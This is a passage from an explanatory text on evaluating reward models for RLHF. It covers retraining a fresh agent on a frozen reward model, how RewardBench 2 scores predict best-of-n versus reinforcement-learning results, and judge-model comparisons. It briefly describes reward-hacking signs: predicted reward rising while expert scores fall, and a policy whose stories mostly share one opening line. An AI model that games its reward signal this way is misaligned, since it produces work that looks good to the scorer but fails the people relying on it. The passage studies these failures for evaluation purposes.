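The most demanding test is to freeze the finished reward model and use it to train a new agent from the original starting point. Ibarz and colleagues did this in Atari games and found that some reward models worked only while feedback continued.

Ye and Benton ran this test on their story-writing task, using reward models from successive rounds of fine-tuning on the expert's gradings. The new policies recovered the full performance gap with the second- and third-round reward models, but not with the first-round model, which had learned only from stories by the untrained policy.

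An accuracy test at the start of training would have missed this difference. The reward models from all rounds agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from a policy close to the original. Those from later rounds were consistently better only after several hundred training steps, when the stories had changed. A reward model needs to agree with experts on the policy's current outputs, but that agreement can't show how accurate it will remain under further training.

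The result gives some support to collecting feedback in rounds, but it comes from a single task. Each round also added new gradings, so the later reward models had learned from more examples as well as more recent ones. A fairer comparison would give the first-round model an equal number of extra gradings of the untrained policy's stories.

For the office agent, the remaining 600 judgments are enough for six checks on the new agent as it trains. If the new agent's quality holds up, the company has some reason to reuse the reward model later without collecting all the feedback again. If the predicted reward rises while the experts' scores fall, the reward model needs continued feedback whenever an agent trains on it. The new agent should stay in the simulated office throughout, because it starts with none of what the old agent learned about leaks.

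### What benchmark scores predict

Benchmarks measure how well reward models pick out the better responses in a fixed collection. A reliable published score could replace much of the team's own testing for free, but RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, soon became a poor guide to training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

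*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. Most are previously unpublished questions from real users. The prompts cover six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

The benchmark predicts well how reward models perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests. The quality of the chosen responses correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) had already reported a similar relationship for its own scores on code and mathematics.

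The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model, with 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Tulu's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine sound models built on Tulu | 50 to 69 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu that learned from deliberately reversed preferences | 6 to 42 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
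| Two built on Tulu that learned from comparisons on other kinds of prompts | 66 to 67 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69 to 73 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Reward models with very low scores were indeed bad. Among the nine sound ones, however, higher scores did not visibly lead to better results. The best result came from the model with the second-lowest score, and the three with the highest scores barely improved Tulu. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the model the reward model was built on and the model being trained, and they found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model in their own set-up instead of downloading the reward model itself.

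Best-of-n sampling is probably easier to predict because the reward model only chooses among the language model's ordinary responses, much as it does in the benchmark.

Later work mostly agrees that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, compared its ranking of reward models with their ranking after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six models, which would be too few to distinguish 0.37 from chance.

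A fixed test can still be informative when the differences are large. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that decide whether answers to science questions meet a rubric's criteria. An 8-billion-parameter judge wrote out its verdicts. For a 1.7-billion-parameter one, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal activations. On a fixed set of answers, the smaller judge agreed much more closely with GPT-4o's labels, scoring 0.84 against 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The policy trained with the smaller judge also reached a higher rubric score, 0.643 against 0.594, and the larger judge took almost 11 times as long to judge answers.

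*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite with judges that compare two short stories. Some judges gave a verdict directly, and others reasoned in writing first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference model on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges trained policies, the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating from that reference model in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

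This result is tentative. The reference model learned from votes on Reddit stories and also gives direct verdicts, so it may share some of the direct judges' preferences. A different language model preferred the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a direct judge's policy had the same opening line, so a high rating from the reference model doesn't guarantee good writing.

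The result also seems to conflict with Ye and Benton's, whose reward models held up much better when they wrote an assessment before giving a score. The results may differ because Ye and Benton trained their models on an expert's critiques or with access to them, whereas the reasoning judges were rewarded only for reaching the right verdict. Nothing corrected poor reasoning that happened to reach the right verdict, and such reasoning may fail on new kinds of stories. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

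For the office agent, a benchmark can narrow a long list of candidate reward models to a few, preferably built on the same language model as the agent. To choose among these, the team should use each in a short training run and have experts judge the resulting agents. Ideally, the candidates tested would include versions saved partway through the reward model's training and at least one model larger than the agent. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, training a 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter direct judge worked better than training it with any smaller judge.
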